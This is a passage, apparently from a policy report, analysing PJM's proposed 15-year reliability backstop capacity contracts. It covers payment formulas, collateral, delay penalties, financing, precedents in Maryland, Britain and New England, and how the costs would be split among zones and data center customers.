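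A plant with more capacity than it committed can sell the surplus in the ordinary auctions and keep the revenue. The averaging also gives it a small bonus. In an example from PJM, a plant with a 50 MW contract sells 50 MW at $250 and later sells one more megawatt at $75. The later sale lowers its average price to $246.57, which reduces the repayment it owes on the contracted 50 MW. Its total income rises by $246.57 a day, more than three times the $75 sale price.

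### Which market prices count

PJM's *Draft Manual Language for Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) counts only auctions held after the backstop auction toward the market price. The delay makes this rule more important because the annual auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 will probably both be over before PJM picks the backstop winners. For those two years, a winner would sell its capacity only in the smaller auctions PJM uses to adjust for changes. The first annual auction open to winners would be the 2030/2031 auction, due in May 2027, the same month PJM expects to announce the backstop results.

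The $600 case in the table could therefore arise only from 2030/2031 onward. FERC applied the price collar to all capacity auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030, including the smaller ones, according to Troutman Energy Report. In those years, a plant with a $500 contract will probably receive a top-up. After that the collar expires, and prices could rise above $500, as they did when PJM reran the July auction without it.

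PJM also plans to redesign the capacity market during the life of these contracts, and says that winners must remain capacity resources under any new design and meet its requirements. But the formula compares the contract price with a market price. If PJM replaced the annual auction with something that produced no comparable price, it would have to write a new formula for contracts that developers had already borrowed against.

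### Offers at $0

Winners have to offer their capacity into every ordinary auction at $0. The owner of an existing plant might offer at $150 because they would close the plant rather than run it for less. A backstop winner doesn't need a minimum price, since its contract makes up for a low one. At $0, PJM will almost certainly accept the capacity and count it toward the reliability requirement. The $0 offer could also lower the price other plants receive.

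The rule protects customers from paying for the same capacity twice. If a winner could ask for $700 in the annual auction and lose, PJM might buy replacement capacity while the plant still collected its contract payments. PJM prevents this by requiring the $0 offer and by paying the top-up only on megawatts that the plant has sold in an ordinary auction.

A winner must offer the capacity it committed or its current accredited capacity, whichever is lower. Once it has sold the capacity, it has the same duties as any other seller and faces the same penalties for failing to perform in an emergency. PJM assessed about $1.8 billion in such penalties after a winter storm in December 2022, though a settlement later reduced the total.

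### Changes in accreditation

The seller bears the risk that PJM lowers the plant's accreditation rating. At the fleet average rating of about 78%, a developer would need about 641 MW of installed capacity to supply the 500 MW in the example. If the rating fell to 70%, the same plant would have 449 MW of accredited capacity, and its owner would lose about $9.4 million a year.

A higher rating would help the owner less than a lower one would hurt. At 86%, the plant would have about 51 MW extra, which the owner could sell only at the market price. At $325, that would bring in about $6.1 million. A developer who thinks its rating is equally likely to rise or fall should therefore expect to lose a little on average, and bid a higher price to compensate.

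Timing matters too, because a plant whose rating falls before an annual auction sells less capacity, while one whose rating falls afterward has promised capacity it no longer has. In another of PJM's examples, a plant with a 50 MW contract at $250 has sold all 50 MW in the market at $200 but can supply only 45 MW. PJM charges it 1.2 times the market price for the missing 5 MW, or $1,200 a day, and pays no top-up on them. The plant's income falls from $12,500 a day to $11,050, so losing 10% of its capacity costs it 11.6% of its revenue. It does not owe the separate charge for late plants, because it is already running.

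Gas developers have some reason to worry about accreditation, and battery developers have more, because battery ratings may fall as more batteries join the grid. PJM can't predict a battery's rating in 2040 any better than developers can, but it controls the method for calculating it. Leaving this risk entirely with the seller is odd, because the seller can neither control it nor insure against it. PJM's reason is presumably that customers should not pay for capacity that no longer helps the grid.

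### Opening late

A plant that misses its first delivery year must pay 20% of its contract price for every megawatt it committed. The 500 MW plant in the example would pay $50,000 a day, or $18.25 million a year. PJM credits the money to the load-serving entities that share the backstop's cost.

The developer may also owe the ordinary penalty for selling capacity it cannot deliver. Because winners must offer into annual auctions held before their plants open, a delayed developer may already have sold its 500 MW at, say, $325. PJM would pay it that price but charge it 1.2 times as much, so the developer would lose another $11.9 million a year. It can avoid this second penalty by buying replacement capacity. If it doesn't, the two penalties cost it about $30.1 million a year.

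A plant that opens a year late also loses a year of contracted revenue, because the contract ends in 2043 regardless. The developer in the example would lose $91.25 million, five times the delay charge, although it would save a year of operating costs. That gives a developer who intends to build a strong reason to finish on time. It does much less to deter one who is unsure about building, because a plant that never opens would not earn that revenue anyway.

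PJM waives the delay charge if the only obstacle is a late grid upgrade, which the developer usually cannot control. The plant's owner has to show that the plant is otherwise ready by producing test energy, and has to ask PJM for temporary permission to deliver what the existing grid can handle. The exception applies to power plants and batteries, but not to demand response. The word "solely" in the rule makes the exception narrow. If the transmission line is two years late and the turbines are six months late, the developer may struggle to show that the line alone caused the delay.

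After three years of delay, PJM cancels the contract for the rest of the term and stops the charge. The waiver for late upgrades, as PJM worded it in July, removes only the charge, not the risk of cancellation. A finished plant still waiting for its connection after three years could apparently lose its contract even if the developer did not cause the delay. Developers will want FERC or PJM to clarify this before they bid, since PJM is not offering winners a faster route through the connection process.

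### Seller collateral

A developer must put up collateral equal to three years of delay charges by the time it submits its offer. In the example, that is 20% of $500, times 500 MW, times 365 days, times three, or $54.75 million. The developer can post cash or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. PJM holds the collateral until a year after the plant opens, so a plant that opens in 2031 could tie up the developer's credit for about five years.

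Small developers often sell their projects before construction to companies that can afford to build them. PJM keeps the original seller's collateral and holds that seller responsible until the new owner has posted its own collateral and accepted the obligations in writing. Each project needs separate collateral, so a company cannot use one letter of credit for several bids.

Because the charge lasts for at most three years, a developer that abandoned the project would lose roughly the $54.75 million it posted as collateral, apart from any penalties in the ordinary auctions. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the 641 MW plant would cost about $1.9 billion, so the collateral is less than 3% of the construction cost. If that cost rose by 10% after the auction, the developer would have to spend another $190 million and might do better to abandon the project. Requiring more collateral would make developers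 more likely to build, but it would also keep out smaller developers and raise everyone's bids.

A lower bid also requires less collateral, even though a low bidder is more likely to have underestimated its costs. A developer who bids $300 posts 40% less than one who bids $500 for the same capacity. The June version of the formula set a minimum of $20 per MW-day, which would have raised the collateral on any bid below $100. PJM dropped the minimum in July. It would have affected few gas plants, but it could have deterred speculative offers from sellers with little capital at stake.

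### Can a developer finance a plant on these terms?

Banks lend to power plants based on predictable revenue. A 15-year capacity price is far more predictable than a series of one-year prices, and it matches the length of many loans. But the contract alone covers too little of the recent cost of a new gas plant.

Keeping the 641 MW plant open would cost roughly $27 million a year, based on the market monitor's estimate of about $149 per MW-day. Subtracting this from the contract revenue leaves about $64 million a year to repay lenders and investors. At 7% interest, that would repay a 15-year loan of about $580 million. The next table compares the loan with the cost of the plant.

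| Construction cost per kW | Cost of the plant | Share a $580 million loan would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $0.7 billion | 82% |
| $2,000 | $1.3 billion | 45% |
| $3,000 | $1.9 billion | 30% |

A cautious bank would lend less, because this calculation leaves no margin for a bad year. The contract could have covered most of the project's cost at 2022 construction prices. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the developer has to raise about $1.3 billion from investors who are counting on energy sales and whatever the plant earns after 2043.

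Energy profits depend on the gap between the price of electricity and the price of gas, and the contract covers neither. If gas prices double and electricity prices don't keep up, the plant runs less and its capacity payments stay the same. The developer can sell its energy in advance or sign a separate energy contract with a data center, but few buyers will fix a price for 15 years. The developer also bears the cost of construction delays, higher interest rates before the loan closes, and grid upgrades that cost more than expected.

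Earnings after 2043 are even harder to count on. When PJM asked FERC to extend the price collar, it argued that higher auction prices might not be needed to attract new plants with the backstop under way (Troutman Energy Report, *PJM Seeks Extension of Price Collar for Capacity Auctions*, 2026). That argument is reasonable in the short term, but an investor could also read it as a warning that a plant without a contract will face a capped market. Hong's *PJM 2028/29 Auction Clears at Cap for Third Straight Year*, written for the credit research firm Octus, also points to growing regulatory risk after the July result.

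The contract should therefore matter most for projects that were already close to viable, such as a gas plant whose developer reserved turbines before prices rose. It could cover the whole cost of a small expansion or demand response, which need little new equipment. A developer starting a large gas plant from scratch would have to bid well above $500 or be optimistic about energy prices.

### Maryland's contract and the Supreme Court

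Maryland tried almost the same contract in 2012, when its utility commission ordered local utilities to sign 20-year contracts for differences with CPV, a company that planned to build a gas plant in the state. CPV would sell its capacity in PJM's auction, and the utilities would pass the contracts' costs or savings on to their customers.

The Supreme Court struck down the program in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016). FERC, which regulates wholesale rates, had decided that sellers in PJM's auction should receive the auction price, but Maryland guaranteed CPV a different price for the same sale. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the Court, kept the ruling narrow. States could still encourage new power plants in other ways, such as by offering tax incentives or building plants themselves, as long as they did not make payment depend on selling capacity in the federal auction.

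PJM's contract makes payment depend on exactly that. It is still easier to defend legally, because the Court objected to a state overriding FERC's rate, whereas FERC itself would approve this rate as part of PJM's tariff. Existing plants could still argue that paying a new plant $500 for capacity when theirs earns $325 is undue discrimination. FERC showed some sympathy for that view before Maryland created its program, when it refused to extend a price guarantee for certain new plants in PJM from three years to ten.

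Even after FERC approves the terms, opponents can appeal its order to a federal court, and FERC could revisit the terms later. Winners would have some protection against changes to the auction after the fact, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FERC could not let PJM alter a capacity auction's rules after sellers had submitted their offers. Lenders will also want to know whether FERC could cut future payments under a contract already in force, which is less clear.

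CPV built its plant without Maryland's guarantee and opened it in 2017. Two of the three plants that New Jersey had chosen for its own 15-year contracts were also built after the courts struck those contracts down. These plants are evidence against the claim that private investors won't build gas plants on one-year prices. But they are limited evidence of what a developer needs now, because the market for gas plants was so good in the mid-2010s. The plants cost perhaps a third as much per kilowatt as the highest recent estimates, and their developers could count on cheap gas from the nearby Marcellus Shale.

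### Great Britain's 15-year agreements

Great Britain has offered 15-year capacity agreements to new power plants since its first capacity auction in December 2014. Existing plants get one-year agreements. A new plant receives the price from the auction it won, adjusted for inflation, for the whole term. The agreement is not a contract for differences, and the plant does not take part in later auctions for the same capacity.

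Britain's first auction showed that a long contract is not much use if the price is low. The price for all the winners was £19.40 per kilowatt a year, or about $83 per MW-day at the exchange rate of the time. New plants made up about 2.6 GW of the capacity selected, including about 1.7 GW from a single gas plant, Trafford Power near Manchester. Its developer could not raise the money to build it, so nearly two thirds of the new capacity was never built.

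Trafford's developer had risked little by bidding, because Britain required collateral of only £5,000 per megawatt, about $7,900 at the time. The British government strengthened its penalties after the early auctions. PJM would require collateral of $109,500 per megawatt at a contract price of $500, about 14 times the British amount, and would check a project's financing plans before accepting its offer. PJM's contract would also pay each winner its own bid, so a developer would know what price it would get, but it could still bid too low in order to win.

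Britain's later auctions brought new capacity, but much of it came from small gas engines and batteries, which developers can build quickly and pay for in stages. Large gas plants came more slowly. PJM's ranking by opening date already favors small, fast projects, so its results could be similar.

British batteries that won 15-year agreements in 2016 had an accreditation rating of about 96%, even if they could run for only half an hour. The following year the government cut the rating for half-hour batteries to about 20% in new auctions, but batteries that already had agreements kept the megawatts they had sold. A PJM battery would have no such protection, so a similar cut would reduce its contract revenue by almost 80%.

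The British scheme's legal approval was less secure than investors had assumed. In November 2018, a European Union court annulled the decision that had cleared the scheme under state aid rules, and payments stopped for almost a year. The government eventually paid what it owed. A long contract between a plant and its regulator depends on the ruling that approved it, which is one reason developers would prefer FERC to settle every part of PJM's plan before bidding opens.

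### New England's price lock

New England's grid operator, ISO New England, offered new plants a shorter price guarantee. They could keep the price from their first capacity auction for up to five years, and FERC allowed up to seven starting with the February 2015 auction. Once the guarantee ended, they received the annual price like other plants.

A seven-year price guarantee was enough to get some projects built. CPV's Towantic gas plant in Connecticut won one in 2015 at $9.55 per kilowatt-month (about $314 per MW-day) and opened in 2018. Other plants won a guarantee but never opened. Invenergy's Clear River plant won one in 2016, but Rhode Island refused it a permit in 2019. NTE Energy's Killingly plant in Connecticut won one in 2019 but missed its development deadlines, so ISO New England, with FERC's permission, canceled its commitment. PJM's price guarantee won't resolve local permitting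 fights like the one in Rhode Island.

FERC ended the price lock for new winners in December 2020. It found that the region no longer needed the guarantee to attract new plants, and that the guarantee distorted the market by treating new and existing plants differently and holding down prices. Plants that had already won a lock kept it. This offers PJM's developers some comfort, since it suggests that FERC will honor long commitments even after it stops offering them.

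New England had more capacity than it needed when FERC ended the lock, while PJM has fallen short in two auctions in a row. But the reasons FERC gave in 2020 apply to any long guarantee that only new plants can get. They explain why PJM presents the backstop as a single purchase, and why a developer who misses it can't count on a second one.

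## How PJM would divide the cost

PJM's July plan would divide the cost of the backstop among zones according to how much large-load demand each expected to add between 2026 and 2028. Load-serving entities would pay each zone's share and pass it on to their customers. FERC sent this part of the plan to a hearing in September. In October PJM proposed measuring growth from the actual summer peak of 2026, but other customers could still have to pay if data centers never open.

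### From the zone to the bill

PJM can charge load-serving entities but not their retail customers. In July its board wrote that "state action will be essential" because PJM has no authority to divide retail costs among individual data centers, the American Public Power Association (2026) reported. A charge therefore reaches a data center in stages:

1. PJM gives each zone a share of the megawatts it buys.
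2. The zone's electric distributor assigns those megawatts to particular customers. PJM calls the assigned amounts Reliability Backstop Obligations.
3. PJM bills the load-serving entities that supply those customers, in proportion to their obligations.
4. Each load-serving entity recovers the money from its customers under state rules.

A zone is only a unit for dividing costs, so it does not receive a bill. Some zones contain smaller areas with their own wholesale meters, such as the territory of a city-owned utility, and PJM would calculate a separate share for each.

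The July formula for a zone's share is:

Zone's share = zone's forecast load additions from 2026 to 2028 ÷ forecast load additions in all participating zones

PJM planned to take both figures from its 2026 load forecast. In its August draft manual, PJM measured the additions by "load adjustments", the large changes that distributors report beyond what PJM's own models include. Most ordinary growth in household demand would not count, nor would data centers already running.

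The formula also does not account for how much generation a load-serving entity already owns. In the Statement of Principles, the White House and the governors asked PJM to divide any cost left over from the data center charge among those short of capacity. PJM would instead divide the whole cost according to growth in demand. A utility with spare old plants would owe as much as one with none if both expected the same new demand and had arranged no new supply for it.

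### A zone with 30% of the purchase

Suppose PJM buys the full 6,831 MW at an average of $555 per MW-day, the most it will pay, and the annual auction price stays at $325. The top-up is $230 per MW-day. A zone with 30% of forecast growth is responsible for 2,049 MW, so its load-serving entities owe:

2,049 MW × $230 × 365 days = about $172 million a year

If the distributor assigns the whole amount to 3,000 MW of new large loads, those customers pay about $57,000 per megawatt a year. They also pay for ordinary capacity, which costs about $111,500 a year per megawatt of peak demand at a price of $325 per megawatt-day. The backstop would therefore raise their total capacity cost by about half.

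A load-serving entity that supplies 1,200 MW of the 3,000 MW would pay 40% of the zone's bill, or about $69 million. If one of its data centers switched suppliers, the obligation would presumably move to the new supplier, as an ordinary capacity obligation does.

If the distributor assigns no obligations, perhaps because its state has no rule for doing so, PJM would charge all customers in the zone according to their existing "peak load contributions". PJM uses this measure of demand at peak times for ordinary capacity charges. If the zone's total load is 20,000 MW, the $172 million comes to about $8,600 per megawatt.

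| | Large loads pay | All customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Load that shares the cost | 3,000 MW | 20,000 MW |
| Yearly cost per MW | $57,000 | $8,600 |
| Paid by the large loads | $172 million | $26 million |
| Paid by everyone else | $0 | $146 million |

The fallback ensures that power plants are paid even if a state does nothing. But it shifts 85% of this zone's cost to customers who did not cause the growth. It saves the data centers $146 million a year, so they would have good reason to prefer that their state never write a rule.

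### Shares fixed for 15 years

Under the July plan, each zone's share would stay the same until the term ends in May 2043. PJM would not have to divide the cost again every year, and a utility could not lower its share by discouraging data centers after the purchase. But any error in the forecast would affect the shares until the contracts end.

In the table below, zone A is forecast to grow by 3,000 MW but grows by only 1,000 MW because developers choose zone B instead. Total growth matches the forecast, and the region still owes about $573 million a year.

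| Zone | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Yearly cost with fixed shares | Yearly cost if shares followed actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 MW | 1,000 MW | $172 million | $57 million |
| B | 2,000 MW | 4,000 MW | $115 million | $229 million |
| All others | 5,000 MW | 5,000 MW | $287 million | $287 million |

Zone A would overpay by about $115 million a year, or $1.7 billion over 15 years if the top-up stayed the same, because of data centers that opened in another zone and possibly another state.

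Growth after 2028 would not change each zone's share of the cost. A zone that adds 5,000 MW of data centers in 2030 would owe nothing extra, although some of the plants PJM buys may not open until 2032. Within a zone, however, the distributor could apparently assign part of an old obligation to a new data center, because PJM modeled the new obligations on its process for ordinary capacity, in which distributors update each customer's contribution every year.

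### FERC's concerns and the October formula

Duwve (2026) reported that FERC's September order described concerns about the division of costs, the buyers' collateral and the terms for leaving PJM, but did not rule any of them unlawful.

The Department of Energy, which intervened in support of FERC, said FERC had recommended revised provisions for "appropriate cost allocation and other reforms". The department wanted PJM to use accurate and transparent information about demand and to protect households and businesses from subsidizing large loads. In its filing, it also suggested that PJM continuously track whether each project opens "or is delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Under the July formula, this tracking would not have changed a zone's share.

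PJM's October version measures the growth in large loads from the actual summer peak of 2026 to the forecast for 2028/2029, according to PJM Inside Lines. Distributors have to report their firm growth shortly before bidding opens in March 2027, so PJM will have more recent information than under the July plan.

Replacing one forecast with a measurement can raise or lower a zone's share. Consider a zone that expected 1,000 MW of large loads in summer 2026 and 2,500 MW in 2028:

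| Case | Large loads in 2026 | Large loads in 2028 | Growth that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July formula | 1,000 MW (forecast) | 2,500 MW | 1,500 MW |
| October formula, data centers late | 600 MW (actual) | 2,500 MW | 1,900 MW |
| October formula, data centers early | 1,300 MW (actual) | 2,500 MW | 1,200 MW |
| October formula, data centers late and forecast cut | 600 MW (actual) | 1,600 MW | 1,000 MW |

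If data centers open late but the forecast for 2028 stays the same, the zone's growth goes up. This is reasonable because those projects still need capacity. The July formula would have treated 400 MW of delayed data centers as already running.

The starting date also means that competing data centers are counted differently. A 500 MW data center that opened in September 2026 adds 500 MW to its zone's share, while an identical one that was at full power on the peak day that July adds nothing. PJM needs some cutoff, and summer 2026 is the last peak before the auction, but the data centers that were already running contributed to the shortfall too.

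The end point is still a forecast that distributors supply. Suppose the zone with 30% of the growth reports 2,000 MW instead of 3,000 MW, while the other zones together report 7,000 MW. Its share falls to 22%. PJM also recalculates the shortfall, which reduces the purchase by about 940 MW. The zone's bill falls from $172 million to about $110 million. The other zones also save a little, so they have no financial reason to object when the report is too low. If the unreported 1,000 MW of data centers then open on schedule, the whole region has less capacity than it needs.

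PJM Inside Lines does not list the fallback among the provisions PJM changed, and it does not mention any later adjustment of the shares. If PJM kept the fallback and does not adjust the shares later, the October version makes a bad starting figure less likely but does little about errors that appear after March 2027.

### Collateral from load-serving entities

A power plant's owner needs someone who will keep paying for 15 years, and many retail suppliers are small companies with few assets. In July, PJM therefore proposed that load-serving entities post $1.5 million in collateral for every megawatt of backstop obligation. They would have had to post it within 90 days of the relevant delivery year, and PJM could have lowered the amount as the remaining obligation shrank.

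A top-up of $230 per MW-day costs about $84,000 per MW a year, so $1.5 million would cover almost 18 years of payments, longer than the 15-year contract. It would cover the whole term even if the top-up averaged $274. PJM may have wanted protection against a fall in the annual auction price, since a price of $175 would raise the top-up on a $555 contract to $380.

At the July rate, the load-serving entity with $69 million in yearly charges would have to post about $1.2 billion in collateral, and the whole region would have to post $10.2 billion. If a bank charged 1% a year for a letter of credit, the collateral would add $15,000 per megawatt to the yearly cost, or about 18% of the top-up. The load-serving entity would pass that on to the data center or decline to serve it.

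A seller who bids $555 has to post about $122,000 in collateral per megawatt, a twelfth of what the buyer's side would have posted. Some difference is reasonable because a seller's collateral covers only three years of delay charges, while a buyer owes money for the whole term. But it is hard to see why PJM needed security for nearly every dollar a buyer owed when it accepted the risk that a developer would abandon a project and lose only a small fraction of the plant's cost.

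The July rule also gave distributors and states a reason not to assign obligations to data centers. If a distributor assigned them, the data centers' suppliers had to post the full $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral. If it assigned none and PJM charged everyone, no collateral was automatically required, and PJM could have asked a particular company for it only under its existing rules on unreasonable credit risk. In the 30% zone, the required collateral would have been about $3.1 billion if data centers paid, and possibly none if households did.

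PJM has since lowered the rate and revised the payment terms, PJM Inside Lines reported. The rate is still uniform, so it apparently does not depend on the company's financial strength. At $500,000 per megawatt, for example, the supplier above would post $410 million, enough for about six years of top-ups at $230. A lower rate makes it easier for suppliers to serve data centers but leaves more of the risk with everyone else who pays for the backstop.

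### When a load-serving entity defaults

If a load-serving entity fails to pay, PJM would divide the unpaid amount among the other entities that pay backstop charges, in proportion to what each already owes. It would presumably use the defaulting entity's collateral first.

Suppose the supplier that owes $69 million a year goes bankrupt and its collateral runs out. The other load-serving entities owe about $505 million among them, so each one's bill would rise by about 14%. An entity that was paying $50 million would pay $57 million. The increase might be brief if another company took over the bankrupt supplier's data centers and its obligation, but it could last until 2043 if the data centers had closed.

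This arrangement keeps the cost away from load-serving entities without backstop obligations, but it concentrates the risk on companies that serve the same industry. A slump in AI spending could bankrupt several data center operators at once, and the remaining suppliers would have to cover the losses while their own customers were struggling.

Households could have to help cover defaults under the fallback, which charges all customers in a zone if the distributor assigns no obligations. The zone's load-serving entities would then pay backstop charges and so share in every default, including defaults by data centers in other states. PJM could have divided each default within its own zone first, which would have fitted better with the idea that each zone pays for its own growth.

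Power plant developers can default too. If a developer doesn't pay its delay charges and its collateral doesn't cover them, the load-serving entities lose the credit they would have received.

### Leaving PJM

A utility that owns transmission lines can leave PJM and join another grid operator or run its own system. If a utility with a 30% share of the backstop left PJM in 2033, the remaining utilities would have to cover its $172 million a year unless a PJM rule prevented it. PJM based its July rule on a 2008 FERC decision that a departing transmission owner must pay for capacity PJM has already acquired for that owner's customers.

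Under that rule, the utility would have to pay all its remaining backstop obligations before it left. PJM would credit the money to the new large loads that stayed. The utility could then try to recover the cost from its own large customers.

PJM defined the payment as the "remaining notional value" of the utility's share, which is ambiguous. With ten years left, the 30% zone would owe about $1.7 billion if the value meant a top-up of $230, or about $4.2 billion if it meant the full $555 contract price. The smaller figure is closer to the harm to the customers who stay, because they can still use the capacity and pay only the difference between the contract and market prices. Nobody can know that difference in advance, so any single payment would be based on a guess about auction prices up to 2043.

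PJM wrote a separate rule for a departing utility whose territory contains more of the backstop's generation than of its load. The utility would first have to pay for a "pseudo-tie", which lets PJM treat a plant outside its territory as part of its own system. If that was impossible, the utility would have to either pay the plant the remaining value of its contract or take over the payments. For a 500 MW plant at $500 per MW-day with ten years left, the remaining value is $912.5 million.

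Both rules put the duty on the transmission owner, which may not be the company that buys power for customers. In states with retail competition, a utility can own the wires while dozens of suppliers pay PJM for capacity. Charging the utility for all the suppliers would at least give PJM one large company to collect from.

In October, PJM instead proposed making load-serving entities responsible for backstop charges for the rest of the term, even if they left PJM. This matches the flow of payments more closely, and it appears to create a continuing duty rather than one very large payment. It offers less protection if a supplier closes down altogether, because PJM would have only the collateral, which it lowered in the same filing.

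Under the August draft, an area with backstop obligations keeps them even if its utility later leaves the capacity auction and secures its own capacity while remaining in PJM.

### A data center that never opens

Suppose a developer signs a service agreement for a 1,000 MW data center in the 30% zone, and the distributor reports it as firm. PJM buys capacity in spring 2027, but the developer loses its tenant that summer and cancels the project. The contracts with power plants still run until 2043.

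If the zone's share is fixed, its bill stays at $172 million. The table shows what happens as less of the expected 3,000 MW appears. In the last row there are no large loads, so PJM charges the zone's other 17,000 MW of load.

| New large loads that open | Customers who pay | Yearly cost per MW |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 MW | Large loads | $57,000 |
| 2,000 MW | Large loads | $86,000 |
| 1,000 MW | Large loads | $172,000 |
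| 0 MW | All other customers | $10,100 |

Each cancellation raises the cost for the data centers that did open. The last one remaining would pay $172,000 per megawatt for the backstop, more than it would pay for its ordinary capacity, and its owner would surely ask the state to share the cost more widely. The distributor might agree, since households would have to pay the whole amount if that data center left.

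The buyer collateral would come too late to solve this problem. If PJM keeps the July timing, load-serving entities would post collateral for 2028/2029 no earlier than March 2028, about ten months after PJM announces the winning plants. The collateral protects against a supplier that stops paying its bill, but a data center canceled in those ten months may never have had a supplier.

The October version helps if a developer cancels before distributors report their growth. PJM would leave the project out of both the zone's share and the shortfall, and nobody would pay for it. The Department of Energy's idea of continuous tracking could help with later cancellations by letting PJM move costs to zones where data centers did open. But those zones would be paying for someone else's canceled project, and if data centers failed to open across the whole region, PJM would have nowhere to move the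 cost.

Delays cause a smaller version of the same problem. If the 1,000 MW data center opens two years late and the distributor charges only customers that are operating, the other 2,000 MW of large loads would pay an extra $57 million a year during the delay. A data center that opens on time but uses half the power it requested could pay half its expected share if the distributor bases obligations on measured demand.

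The local utility is best placed to charge a data center whose forecast demand never appears, since it already signs the service agreement that makes the project firm. For 1,000 MW, a minimum payment or deposit in that agreement would have to cover a third of the zone's bill, about $57 million a year or $860 million over 15 years. Developers who are unsure of their tenants would resist such terms, but a utility that insisted on them would get a more accurate forecast.

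### Positions of the parties

Six organizations that represent consumers in Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania foresaw this problem in March, when PJM was considering an earlier version of the plan. The Joint Consumer Advocates (2026) objected that PJM would bill load-serving entities or zones whether or not they served any data centers, and leave the states to decide who paid. They asked what a state could do with a bill for data centers that did not exist. They also argued that this billing approach departed from the Statement of Principles, which assigns costs to load-serving entities "with new data centers".

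The July plan addressed part of the objection by dividing costs according to large-load growth and letting distributors assign them to particular customers. It did not address "ghost load", the advocates' term for data centers that appear only in forecasts. A zone would still owe money for these data centers, and under the fallback, the zone's ordinary customers would pay it.

The advocates wanted data centers, or companies acting for them, to submit binding bids for the capacity they needed. They cited Adam Smith's point that a very poor man's wish for a coach and six horses is not a demand the market can satisfy, and argued that requests to utilities likewise show what developers would like rather than what they will pay for. A developer that bid for 1,000 MW would post collateral at the start and would still owe the money if it canceled its project.

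The advocates' plan addressed the board's later worry that voluntary buyers would buy too little. Under the plan, from June 2028 a new large load could connect only if its supplier had bought enough backstop capacity, the data center had brought its own, or the grid operator could cut its power before calling on customers who are paid to reduce demand. A company that bought nothing would have less reliable service. This matches costs to their causes better than PJM's formula does, but it depends on a rule for cutting off data centers. FERC rejected PJM's version of that rule in October, so the advocates' plan would now need a different one, probably with help from the states.

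They also wanted PJM to remove new data centers from the demand forecast for its annual auctions. Otherwise, households protected from the backstop charge could still pay more for ordinary capacity because of those data centers.

Utilities report the growth that determines a zone's share of the charge, and many also buy power for customers and would have to post collateral. Howland reports that the consultancy ICF concluded that PJM's October revisions reduce the risks to utilities. Two obvious reasons are the lower collateral and a more recent count of data centers. The effect on city-owned utilities and cooperatives is more mixed, because PJM also removed the opt-out for those that could not pass the cost to their large customers.

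Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March, promising to "build, bring, or buy" new supply for their data centers and to cover its full cost. The pledge does not commit them to pay whatever PJM assigns to them. A company can keep it by building its own plant, and large customers told PJM during the spring that they preferred to negotiate contracts directly.

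The advocates pointed out that these companies can afford the cost. In March, Microsoft had the highest credit rating, AAA, and Amazon, Google and Meta were not far below. Oracle's rating was BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, and the advocates listed no rating for OpenAI or xAI. A parent company's wealth would protect other customers only if the parent signed or guaranteed the contract. Many data centers belong to separate companies that rent them out, and if one of those companies failed, PJM could not bill the tenant's parent.

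## How states decide which customers pay

In most cases, PJM can bill the cost of the backstop only to load-serving entities, because data centers buy electricity at retail and states regulate retail rates. State commissions and legislatures then decide whether data centers or households pay. Several states have detailed rules that make data centers pay for power lines. The rules on who pays for capacity are less settled, even in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state.

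As a narrow exception, PJM can directly bill a very large customer that acts as its own load-serving entity, where state law allows this. For everyone else, FERC reaffirmed the states' role in a December 2025 order on data centers that share a site with a power plant. It found that only states can decide how the transmission costs of serving those data centers are passed on to individual retail customers, according to Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*.

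A state commission can choose which customers pay for the backstop, but it can't stop a utility from recovering the cost. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that states must let utilities recover wholesale costs that FERC has approved.

### What PJM needs from the states

In its July filing, PJM told FERC that its plan "relies on each of the PJM states" to refine which retail customers should pay, Utility Dive reported. Each state would also choose its own definition of a large load. Electric distributors would assign the obligations as their state commissions directed. Conboy promised to give states information from the Large Load Registry and PJM's billing systems. If a commission does nothing, the zone's customers would share the charge under PJM's fallback.

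In his May letter to the governors, Mills wrote that without state rules "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". He also warned that the confusion could provoke protests at FERC and discourage companies from taking part in the auction.

Some of the governors had hoped to avoid deciding which customers pay. In April, the PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) asked PJM to charge new data centers directly, if possible. It made an exception for states like Virginia, where utilities own power plants and the commission had already created a rate class for large customers. The request did not fit well with the governors' January promise to use their own authority over retail rates.

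The governors' letter also defined a new data center as one that opens after 1 July 2027, while PJM now measures growth from the summer of 2026. A 200 MW data center that opens in January 2027 would add to its zone's bill but would not count as new under the letter's definition. Other customers would have to cover $11.4 million a year for it, at the $57,000 per megawatt from the earlier example where large loads pay for everything.

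### How a large-load tariff works

Most states begin by putting data centers in a separate rate class, a group of customers whose costs a utility calculates together. Households form one class and small businesses another. If data centers share a class with factories and hospitals, the utility averages their costs, and a commission cannot easily charge data centers without also charging the others.

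Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, will introduce a rate class called GS-5 in January 2027. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) limits the class to customers that need at least 25 MW on one site and have a load factor of at least 75%, meaning their average demand is at least three quarters of their peak. Data centers usually qualify because they run day and night.

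A new GS-5 customer signs a 14-year contract, which can include up to four years to reach full demand. A data center that contracts for 100 MW but uses only 40 MW still pays for distribution and transmission as if it used 85 MW, and for generation as if it used 60 MW. If it closes after six years, it owes the minimum charges for the remaining eight. Dominion can reduce this exit fee if it reassigns the capacity to another customer.

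The data center also has to post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, the same rate PJM proposed for load-serving entities in July. For 100 MW, that is $150 million, though a company with strong credit can reduce it to as little as $45 million. Dominion releases a fourteenth of the collateral each year.

These terms protect other customers from the cost of unused wires and much of the cost of unused power plants. They provide much less protection from PJM capacity costs, because the commission accepted Dominion's proposal to leave those costs out of the minimum generation charge. The exit fee also excludes them, because it covers only minimum charges. If the 100 MW data center closed after six years, Dominion would have no guaranteed payment from it toward a backstop obligation that runs until 2043.

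The contract terms apply only to customers that sign and begin service in 2027 or later. PJM will count firm projects in early 2027, and many of those projects will already have signed agreements. Much of the growth that PJM charges to Dominion's zone could therefore come from data centers that never agreed to the exit fee or the collateral.

### Passing the charge to named customers

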